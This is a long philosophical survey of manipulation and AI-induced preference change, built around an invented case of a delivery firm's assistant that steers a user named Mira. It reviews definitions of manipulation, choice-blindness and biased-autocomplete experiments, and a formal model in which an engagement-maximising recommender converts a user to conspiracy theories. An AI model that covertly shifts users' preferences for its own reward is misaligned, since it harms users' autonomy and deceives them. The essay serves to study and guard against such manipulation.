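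The change would matter most to anyone designing a rule for discounting preferences. A rule based on whether a preference had shifted to fit the available options would cover Mira in history B, whose change of mind may be harmless. It could easily miss history E, because the delivery firm's assistant might have steered her the same way if the bus had never stopped running.

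## What separates manipulation from education and honest persuasion

Everyone in this debate has to explain how brainwashing differs from teaching, since nobody thinks that all influence on preferences does damage. That includes sceptics about adaptation who blame Beth's brainwashers for what is wrong with her new passion for philosophy.

Mira's histories E and F are a good test of this distinction. In F, the delivery firm's assistant gave her accurate reasons, which looks like honest persuasion. In E, it talked to her for months about wet bus stops. Most people would probably call that manipulation, even though every remark may have been true.

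### Neither argument nor force

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of reasons to offer her. He could charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, or let her know that he will sulk. People call all of these tactics manipulation, and none of them is rational persuasion or coercion. But not all influence between these two is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is also trying to influence the employer without arguments or threats, and hardly anyone objects.

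Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence, because they want the word to pick out facts that could explain why an influence is wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may have done the right thing. On a common view, manipulation is presumptively wrong, but other considerations can outweigh the wrong, as in the bomb case, or mean that nothing wrong was done, as with misdirection in sport.

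### Four definitions and their exceptions

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason covers either too little or too much. On a strict version, the influence must change what people want without giving them anything to think about, as subliminal advertising would if it worked. This excludes nearly everything Irving might do, since even a guilt trip gives Tonya plenty to think about. A looser version covers any influence that avoids conscious deliberation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the counterexample of testimony. People usually take a credible speaker's word without consciously reasoning about it, and the speaker has not manipulated them.

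Some philosophers reply that manipulation subverts reason without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator needs the victim's ability to act on reasons and turns it against her. This account fits E better, since the assistant relied on Mira to draw conclusions from what she heard. But it is hard to apply until we know which of Mira's reasons matter, because her own convenience and her neighbours' needs may favour different schemes.

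Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 he defined it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to what is most relevant to her choice. The last ideal explains what is wrong with selective framing. The bus stops really were wet, but Mira came to give them more attention than they deserved. In this version of the definition, the influencer's own ideals set the standard, so a friend who sincerely thinks wet bus stops matter enormously does not manipulate her by going on about them.

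Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a counterexample. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. This is emotional blackmail, but Carola need not have any false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle has more recently replied that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake. But Carola may correctly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than letting Mark hurt himself.

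Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The victim is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it. Colburn's test for covert influence depends instead on whether the influence would still explain the preference once the person knew about it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define manipulation much as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum do, and describe a manipulated person as someone who feels "played" and cannot understand her own motives.

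The best-known counterexample is an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still feel at home. Klenk also objects that this definition puts some of the burden on victims, because it suggests they could end the manipulation by getting better at spotting it. The definition remains popular. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a technical paper on language models, emphasises hidden intentions and emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities.

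Klenk proposes that manipulators choose a method because it works and are indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Unlike an honest persuader, a manipulator would not switch methods just because the current one failed to help the listener see her reasons. The proposal covers the estate agent and Mark, neither of whom cares whether his method reveals any reasons. It also covers people who manipulate without meaning to, such as someone who sulks because he is consumed by the need to get his way.

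In one of Klenk's own examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment notices that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. Klenk counts this as manipulation. But the voters accepted good arguments, and it would be odd to discount their support for protecting the environment because of what the politician privately thinks.

The four definitions give different verdicts on Mira's two histories.

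| Manipulation is | History E | History F |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Probably not, since she thought about what she heard | No |
| Trickery | Yes, if someone meant her to give the wrong things too much attention | No |
| Hidden exploitation of weakness | Yes, if someone meant to exploit a weakness she could not easily notice | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the firm cared only about what worked | Yes, if the firm would have been as happy to mislead her |

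The last verdict on F may be a fair criticism of the firm, but it is no reason to discount a preference that Mira formed by checking accurate information. Klenk can accept this, because he doubts that manipulation is conceptually connected to loss of autonomy at all. Asking how the influence affected her beliefs, emotions and attention seems a more useful way to decide how much authority her preference has. Noggle's list of ideals helps here even if his definition of manipulation is too narrow.

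Manipulation may also have no single definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that it is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and being hard to see through, none of which is always present. On this view, there is no sharp boundary between manipulating people and influencing them in other ways. Anne Barnhill suggests that ethicists identify the feature that prompted a complaint of manipulation and ask whether that sort of influence is bad.

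### Steering that nobody intended

Suppose the firm's engineers never thought about bus stops. They set the assistant to try different ways of talking and keep whichever led to more orders. Remarks about rain increased orders, so the assistant made more of them. Mira's attention is just as distorted as if a salesman had planned it, but nobody attempted to distort it, so Noggle's definition does not apply. Susser and his co-authors' definition does not apply either if it requires an intention to exploit her.

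This can easily happen. Klenk describes software that tests several designs for a web page and automatically installs the winner, which may succeed by tricking customers or wearing them down. Language models can pick up manipulative habits from the novels and internet posts in their training data. Developers also often train them on human ratings, and a model could earn high ratings by sounding authoritative when it is wrong.

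The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several possible responses. We could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that the assistant manipulates anyone. We could say that it manipulates Mira only in a looser sense. Or we could blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent it, as we blame a builder whose wall falls down even though he didn't intend it to.

Klenk prefers to interpret indifference in terms of function. The function of a recommender system's next-video button is to keep people watching, and if revealing reasons is not part of its function, the influence is manipulative. He admits that this might make all generative AI manipulative, including the assistant in F, since a system does not aim to reveal reasons just by producing likely text. He tentatively suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed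 to show this particular user her reasons. This comparison should separate E from F, but only because it looks at what the assistant told Mira and no longer at why. Someone also has to decide which reasons an ideal adviser would have mentioned.

The comparison would have to cover whole conversations. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harm from AI companions usually develops over the course of a relationship, and that no single response need be defective. For example, many small affirmations can make a delusion more coherent. Similarly, each of the assistant's remarks to Mira, read alone, is a true statement about the weather.

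### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation without a human manipulator along four dimensions. The first is incentives. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. One can find incentives by drawing arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those things to its reward. The system has an incentive to control anything on a path from its actions to its reward. In Mira's case, the path runs from the assistant's remarks to her preferences, to her orders, and to the reward. The period over which the system adds up its rewards also matters. No recommender can make someone addicted with one video, but a system rewarded over months could increase its reward by changing someone's preferences slowly.

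A system can have incentives to manipulate people even if no human intends it to. But these incentives do not define manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on them, and a randomly initialised system could, with tiny probability, behave in a thoroughly manipulative way without one. Identifying incentives is mainly useful for prevention, since Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a large share of manipulative behaviour.

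Intent can still be a criterion for manipulation by AI systems, but only in a reduced sense. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends to do something if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not require consciousness or excuse the designers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports a more exact test from Ward and co-authors, under which a system intentionally causes an outcome if some alternative policy would be equally good for the system were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

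In an invented example, the assistant gets six orders a month from Mira if it dwells on wet bus stops and four if it gives her a balanced account. If she would come to prefer staying at home whatever it told her, the balanced account would also bring in six orders, and the assistant would have no reason to dwell on wet bus stops. It therefore dwells on them because this changes her preference, which makes the change intentional by Ward's test.

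Without some notion of intent, one could not distinguish a system that steers people systematically from one that does so once while trying things out at random. Jones and Bergen similarly argue that a model that makes random errors differs from one that misleads people only when this earns a reward, and that the two probably pose different risks. But tests of intent often require knowing a system's goals and how it represents the world, which is seldom easy with language models.

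Covertness depends on what the affected person knows, so an influence can be covert without a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and does not accept it has been coerced. The second claim seems too strong, because the buyers who smell the cookies may resent the trick even though nobody has forced them to do anything.

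AI influence also counts as covert too easily. Even designers do not fully understand how their models work, so Mira is ignorant of a great deal in F as well as in E. Her ignorance presumably matters only when it concerns things that would change how much weight she gives to what she hears. She needs to know that the assistant is leaving out the pleasant parts of a trip to town, but she does not need to know how a language model works, any more than she needs to know how a friend's brain works.

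Harm is also independent of anyone's intentions, but people disagree about which changes in belief or preference are harmful. Harm does not distinguish manipulation from other bad influences either, and not all manipulation is harmful. A cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level may manipulate customers to their benefit. Condemning all deliberate influence would avoid the disagreement about harm, but it would also condemn education. A system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises has an incentive to change what the pupil believes, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive.

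All four dimensions can therefore apply without a human manipulator, though intent has to mean something closer to systematic steering. Covertness and harm seem most relevant to the authority of Mira's preference, because they concern what happened to her. Incentives and intent are better predictors of whether the system will do the same to other people. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. The scale of AI influence lends some support to that view, since a popular assistant may affect millions of people, while a pushy friend affects only a few.

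### Three ways to fall in love with jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann asks what makes a change in someone's values legitimate. She thinks judging such a change by its result is confusing, because the change also alters the standard for judging it. A person who has come to love jazz is glad she did, while her earlier self would have seen no point in it. But we can still judge the process, much as we can call an election fair without liking the winner.

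In her examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something valuable, so he spends weeks listening attentively until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz at first, but becomes obsessed within weeks after a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it.

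Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends largely on how much the person determined the process and whether she could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change does well on both counts. Elsa may have freely chosen her first meetings with the cult, but its methods then undermined her control. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to explore jazz, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

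These criteria are not enough on their own to deal with history E. Mira could have stopped talking to the assistant on any day, but she had no reason to, because she did not know what it was leaving out. The ability to change course protects people only if they can tell when they need to. Ammann also accepts that her standard will sometimes rule out good results. For example, it would not be legitimate under her standard to press a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful.

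Education is a harder case for Ammann's criteria, which she presents as only a starting point. A six-year-old does not choose to learn to read and cannot stop the lessons. One possible answer is that reading and arithmetic make her better at questioning what adults tell her, including what she learned at school, whereas the cult's methods make Elsa worse at questioning the cult. This would also explain why education becomes less like manipulation as children grow up. Klenk thinks parents often manipulate small children, and that this becomes less acceptable as the children get better at responding to reasons.

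Making someone more autonomous does not justify every method of doing so. Suppose a teacher tricks a reluctant student into taking a course that sharpens her critical thinking. The student may be more autonomous afterwards, but persuading her would still have been better.

### Permissible change and manipulation

In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from preference manipulation. They argue that AI systems that change behaviour also change preferences, because people often come to like what they already do, so a defence of such systems that considers only behaviour is incomplete.

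Franklin and colleagues base their distinction on what they call preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences form. These differ from the second-order desires in Frankfurt's theory. A man might be glad to like exercise but object to acquiring the taste by hypnosis. Franklin and colleagues think people have strong reason to want influences that are not manipulative, are meant to serve their best interests and help them towards their own goals. They take their account of manipulation from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says an influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also use Colburn's work to classify induced addiction as unacceptable and deliberate learning as acceptable.

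They never define "permissible" exactly, and the three conditions are too strict if each is necessary. A shop assistant who truthfully explains why a coat is warm may be thinking only of the commission, but it seems permissible for the customer to end up wanting the coat. The condition about goals is also hard to apply when the influence changes the goals themselves. For example, loving jazz was not one of Daniel's goals when he began.

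Asking people how they want their preferences to form is still attractive because it leaves much of the decision to them. People may disagree, for example, about whether they want an app to shame them into running. But these wishes can also be influenced. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users that covert influence is a legitimate form of persuasion. The users would then approve of how the system treats them, but he thinks designers should not simply revise their idea of manipulation to fit that approval.

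### Preventing a change can also be a wrong

Ammann argues that an AI system can also wrong people by leaving their preferences as it finds them. A society that systematically kept people like Daniel from exploring new interests would be authoritarian, even if it never made anyone want anything. Mill defends people's freedom to change their minds because they have often been mistaken about what is valuable.

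She is most concerned about what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When people express a value as a simple measure, they start to notice what the measure captures and overlook the rest. A student who judges her education by her grades may stop noticing whether she is curious about anything, and so be less likely to correct the measure. AI systems could strengthen this effect by pursuing a fixed measure more thoroughly than people would. A human recruiter who meets an unusual applicant may realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities, but software that ranks applicants by the old criteria would reject that applicant before a recruiter could meet them.

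It is less clear when a failure to broaden someone's tastes becomes a wrong. A bookshop that sells only crime novels does not wrong its customers, because they can go to another shop. An assistant that chose nearly everything a person read, watched and heard about would be different, especially if it performed better when she was easy to predict. Suppose Mira reached her preference for deliveries by herself, as in history A, and her assistant then learned that she likes staying in. If it never mentioned the choir that had started in town, it would tell her nothing false and leave her preference unchanged. But she might have loved the choir and would have had no way of finding out.

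## Whether people can recognise a preference that was induced in them

Several theories depend on how Mira would react if someone told her how the delivery firm's assistant had steered her in history E. Christman asks whether the news would alienate her from her preference, and Colburn asks whether the steering would still explain the preference once she knew about it. Endorsement theories also rely on what people would say on reflection, even those that give the preference's history no role.

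To decide whether people can recognise a preference that was induced in them, philosophers usually imagine how the person would react. Psychologists have run relevant experiments, mostly by changing what people think they chose, or what they think about an issue, and checking whether they notice.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. They missed the swap about as often when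 the two faces looked very different as when they looked similar. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice choice blindness.

Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found participants' explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not there had been a swap. Some participants mentioned features that only the photograph they had not chosen had, so those features cannot have been their original reasons. A few gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a picture of a woman who looked solemn.

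People also miss changes to opinions that matter more to them than a stranger's face. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers on a survey of moral opinions. They found that 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and that many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. They asked 160 people about twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions, such as petrol taxes. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over their answers. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. When they did, they usually assumed they had misread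 the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions then moved towards that total by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in the control group.

The effect on voting may not be reliable. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered participants' political answers in Argentina and found no change in their voting intentions.

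In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with a task that AI developers use to train their models, picking the better of two chatbot answers. Fifty people did the task, and 91% of 200 swaps went unnoticed. One participant chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. It was replaced with one that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant defended the replacement as specific and accurate. Nine people who had not objected to any swaps described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed and kept quiet, or the questionnaire may have given them the idea.

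These results suggest that readily defending a view is poor evidence that it is one's own. Westlund thinks a woman's deference to her husband is her own if she is prepared to answer for it, but people can apparently answer for a position they rejected a few minutes earlier. In Westlund's defence, the experimenters did not argue back, and someone who had only just made up her reasons might have given way at the first serious objection.

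### What was left a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether altering people's answers has lasting effects on their political attitudes. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people rated twelve political proposals on a tablet and then went over four of their ratings with the experimenter. The tablet had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale. Half the participants had only to confirm their ratings, while the other half also explained them. Participants corrected about half of the altered ratings.

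A week after people accepted a false rating, their opinions were still about 10 points out of 100 closer to it if they had only confirmed it, and about 20 points closer if they had argued for it. These figures exclude the ratings people corrected, which tended to be the ones they were surest of. With those included, altered ratings moved about 5 points further than unaltered ones in the first experiment and about 7 points further in the second.

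Endorsement theories treat reflection as a way of checking a preference. The difference between confirming and explaining poses a difficulty for them, because giving reasons seems to have strengthened the false opinion here. People who had to explain their ratings also corrected slightly more of them, so explaining may have helped some people notice the change, but that difference could be due to chance. People who did better on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more.

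Strandberg and colleagues do not conclude that the participants were irrational. If a form shows that I support a policy, and I believe I filled it in, I have good evidence that I support the policy. But the evidence is false, and I have no reason to suspect it.

Memory can change along with opinion. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when participants missed an alteration to one of their answers, they later misremembered that answer in the direction of the alteration 68% of the time. They misreported only 19% of unaltered answers. Someone whose opinion has changed in this way may honestly say that she has always held her present view, so she cannot make the comparison with her earlier view that historical accounts seem to require.

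Participants may still have had some sense that their answers had been altered. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they did not detect the change. However, people may also be more likely to miss changes to opinions they were already unsure of.

### Liking what one has chosen

Elster thought that people give up desires partly to escape cognitive dissonance. Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of this for about seventy years. In the standard design, which *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* credits to Brehm, people rate a set of items such as posters or music albums, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down.

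Chen and Risen objected that this design would produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. In an invented example, Dina's usual rating is 7 for one poster and 5 for another, but her ratings vary a little from day to day, and today she gives both a 6. When she has to choose, she takes the one she really prefers. If she rates them again next week, her ratings will on average be 7 and 5, so the gap will have grown by two points although her tastes are the same. Researchers who select pairs with equal ratings include many pairs where the ratings hide a real difference, and the choice reveals which item the person already liked more.

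*When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a reply by Sagarin and Skowronski, who say that the objection assumes choices are a perfectly reliable guide to preferences. Suppose Dina picks the poster she really prefers with probability *p*. The chosen poster will then come out ahead by an average of 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2 points. Its lead is two points if she always picks the one she prefers, one point if she does so three times in four, and zero if she picks at random. The false effect may therefore be smaller than Chen and Risen suggest, but it disappears only if choices between such items are random.

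Better designs avoid the problem. One has a control group rate everything twice before choosing. Any gap in that group's ratings cannot be an effect of the choice, so researchers can subtract it. Another is the "blind" choice used by Sharot and colleagues, in which people believed they were choosing but were not. Those choices could not reflect what people already liked, yet they still changed later ratings. Sharot and colleagues found the effect for holiday destinations two to three years later.

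Choice blindness experiments offer a similar check, because the experimenters swap the option a participant chose for the one she rejected. If her original tastes alone determined what she liked, she should go on liking the rejected option less than the one she chose. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) discusses evidence that people instead like the swapped-in option more straight after the choice. According to Strandberg and colleagues, this effect had disappeared a week later in the experiment by Taya's team.

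There is therefore good evidence that people can come to like something more merely because they believe they chose it. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests that people often learn their own preferences the way they learn other people's, by observing behaviour and making sense of it afterwards. If so, a person who says she chose a holiday because she liked the place may sometimes have come to like the place because she chose it. But most of these experiments involve options that people liked about equally to begin with, so they don't show that anyone's deepest commitments could form this way.

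### Writing with a one-sided assistant

The assistant in history E repeatedly showed Mira one side of the matter, rather than swapping her answers. The closest experiments to this involve writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

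Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of participants whose view it agreed with said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it disagreed with. About a third of the first group thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, as did about a fifth of the second group.

These answers are a little hard to interpret because the question did not separate reasonableness from balance, and a person might find one-sided suggestions reasonable. Many of those who denied that the assistant had influenced them may also have been right, since the difference between 35% and 45% could arise if the assistant had changed the answers of only one person in ten. The study shows that people are poor at spotting slanted suggestions, but it does not show that most of them were wrong about whether the assistant had influenced them.

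Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose AI assistant's suggestions favoured testing ended up almost half a point closer to that view than people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that about three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

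The second experiment is more useful here because the researchers disclosed the assistant's bias. They recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants of the bias before they wrote and told others straight after. According to Dolan, neither measure reduced the shift in attitudes, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

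This is the best available evidence on disclosure, but the researchers measured only short-term effects. They also told participants that the assistant was biased, but did not show them that it had changed their own opinions. A participant could accept that the suggestions were biased and still assume that she had ignored them. Since the researchers had everyone's earlier answers, a future experiment could show each person how her answer had changed and ask what she thought of the change.

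Warnings sometimes make people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the consensus among economists. It persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. People could see that the chatbot was arguing with them, and the warning gave them a partisan reason to distrust it. But the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so the warning may have made people resist good arguments. A warning that makes people discount everything does not help them recognise which of their opinions to doubt.

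### How much answers change anyway

*Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2026 AI conference paper by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, shows why comparing someone's answers before and after an influence gives only limited evidence of whether it changed her preference. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given facts such as how many children each had and how long each had been waiting. The 404 people in the analysis did this in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

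On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. Some people also seemed to change which facts they cared about. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models from two sessions matched slightly less closely the further apart the sessions were. The true instability may be greater, because more than a thousand other participants dropped out early or failed attention checks.

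In Strandberg's first experiment, people had moved to the other side of the scale a week later on 41% of the questions where they had accepted a false answer as their own, compared with 12% of unaltered questions. In the second experiment, the figures were 47% and 17%. The false answers clearly had an effect, but quite a few of the people who changed sides might have done so anyway.

When people's answers are unstable, it is hard to judge whether a single person's preference was induced, but experiments that assign people to groups at random avoid this problem because the control group's answers are just as unstable. Suppose 15% of people would change their answer to a question anyway, and an assistant changes the answers of another 10%. A researcher with a control group could work out the 10%, but could not say which of the people who switched belonged to it.

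An earlier answer is not necessarily more authentic than a later one either. Some participants in the kidney study came to rely more on the facts they thought most important. They may have been tired, or working out what they really believed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices cannot distinguish these explanations, even when it covers several sessions, because it does not include people's reasons.

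### After the disclosure

None of these researchers told people exactly how one of their opinions had formed and then measured whether they still regarded it as their own. Strandberg and colleagues explained the trick only after their last survey. In the Swedish election study, many participants were surprised when they learned what had happened, and one said with relief, "I'm not a social democrat after all!" That participant was in the group whose voting intentions had not moved, so the remark may not be a repudiation of an induced preference.

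The experiments therefore leave Christman's later test largely untested. The attitude surveys did not measure alienation, and a person could rate the death penalty in line with the assistant's bias while feeling uneasy about why she did so. The experiments also leave his 1991 conditions largely untested. People who knew about the bias in advance still shifted, but they may have tried to resist and failed, and Christman's first condition concerns whether someone would resist, not whether she would succeed.

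If the assistant still explained people's opinions after they learned about it in the debriefing, its influence was not covert in Colburn's sense, so their opinions would, oddly, pass his test. Colburn could answer that they knew only that the assistant was slanted, not that it explained what they now thought. This seems fair, but it means that to apply his test, someone must not only be told about an influence but also believe that it worked on her, and the surveys suggest that people seldom do.

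People's failure to recognise induced preferences is less of a problem for Frankfurt's theory, since he does not require people to know where their desires came from. But it is hard to find out whether someone really endorses a desire. Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely endorse an answer they never gave, and explaining that answer can make them endorse it more. Mele's account depends on whether an influence bypassed a person's capacities, so the person's later opinion of the influence is not decisive. Their own report will also often be too unreliable to show whether the influence bypassed those capacities.

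If Mira learned about the delivery firm and still preferred deliveries, she might say that the buses really were late and that she likes her quiet evenings. Her words would be the same whether she was endorsing her preference for good reasons or rationalising a preference she would have defended whatever she had heard.

Random assignment could help separate these explanations for a group. Suppose researchers randomly gave half of Mira's neighbours an assistant that dwelt on wet bus stops and the other half one that dwelt on the pleasures of the town, then told everyone about the experiment. If each half still preferred what its assistant had favoured, and had plausible reasons, chance would have decided what many of them endorsed. That would be a reason to give their endorsement less weight as evidence, but it wouldn't prove that any particular neighbour was rationalising, because some might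 have discovered a real pleasure they would otherwise have missed.

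## Whether AI-shaped preferences can be identified by a formal rule

People are often poor judges of whether something has induced a preference in them, so a rule that did not depend on their verdict would be useful. The rule would take a description of what a person wants, how her wants respond to an AI system and what the system did, and identify the preferences that the system had shaped in an objectionable way. AI developers have their own reason to want such a rule. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they currently infer from a user, and so fail to allow for later changes in the user. If an assistant can cause those changes, it may succeed by changing what the user wants.

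### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the most precise statement of the problem so far. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI system that learns from rewards. The model consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action turns one situation into another, and a reward, which is a score for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

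The standard model scores steps in only one way, so it assumes that the person whose preferences the scores represent never changes. Carroll and colleagues' version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds a set of "cognitive states", which include anything about the person that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the world around her, and each cognitive state has its own way of scoring steps. If *θ* is a cognitive state, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score that a person in that state would give to an action *a* that turns situation *s* into situation *s′*. A person in one state can also score steps that happen while she is in another, as a sober man can have views about what his friends should do with him when he is drunk.

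A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy achieves the highest expected total of *R*<sub>*θ*</sub> for every set of preferences *θ* that the person could come to have under some policy. Changing preferences do not always create this ambiguity. If Mira would want reminders to take her medicine whether she preferred the bus or deliveries, an assistant could remind her without favoring either preference.

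Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers can find out what a person truly wants, which might otherwise avoid the ambiguity. Developers would have to correct people's answers for every bias, but behaviour alone does not generally reveal which answers are biased. Or they would have to put people into an ideal state of calm and full information, which nobody can reach. The scores in the model are therefore just what the best available method of learning preferences would produce at the time.

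### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which preserves or restores his original dislike. He scores the two actions differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time.

| | Show him conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
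|---|---|---|
| Unconverted Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Unconverted Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to lose interest. Over three steps, showing it every time scores −300 by unconverted Bob's preferences, and doing nothing scores 30. By converted Bob's preferences, showing it every time scores 300 and doing nothing scores −300. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

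Suppose the system maximises Bob's total satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob is still unconverted when he sees it, and each later one scores 100. Over *H* steps, the total is 100(*H* − 2), compared with 10*H* for doing nothing. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system does nothing. With three or more, converting Bob scores higher (100 against 30 at three steps), so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

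A stronger objection from Bob would only delay the conversion. If unconverted Bob scored the first conspiracy theory at −1,000, a system that planned at least thirteen steps ahead would still convert him. He could make his objection grow with the planning horizon, but converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the two Bobs' scores also assumes that they measure satisfaction in the same units, which is disputed even for one person at two times.

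The system could instead follow Bob's initial preferences. This protects him if he starts unconverted, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest by chance, it will convert him again, because it still uses the scores he gave at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because as long as the system keeps him converted, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

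A system can also lock in someone's preferences by preventing new experiences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whichever task they do. One player starts out caring only about delivering finished dishes. A robot that maximises this player's initial preferences has an incentive to keep the player away from the onions, because the player would come to enjoy handling them.

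### Eight objectives

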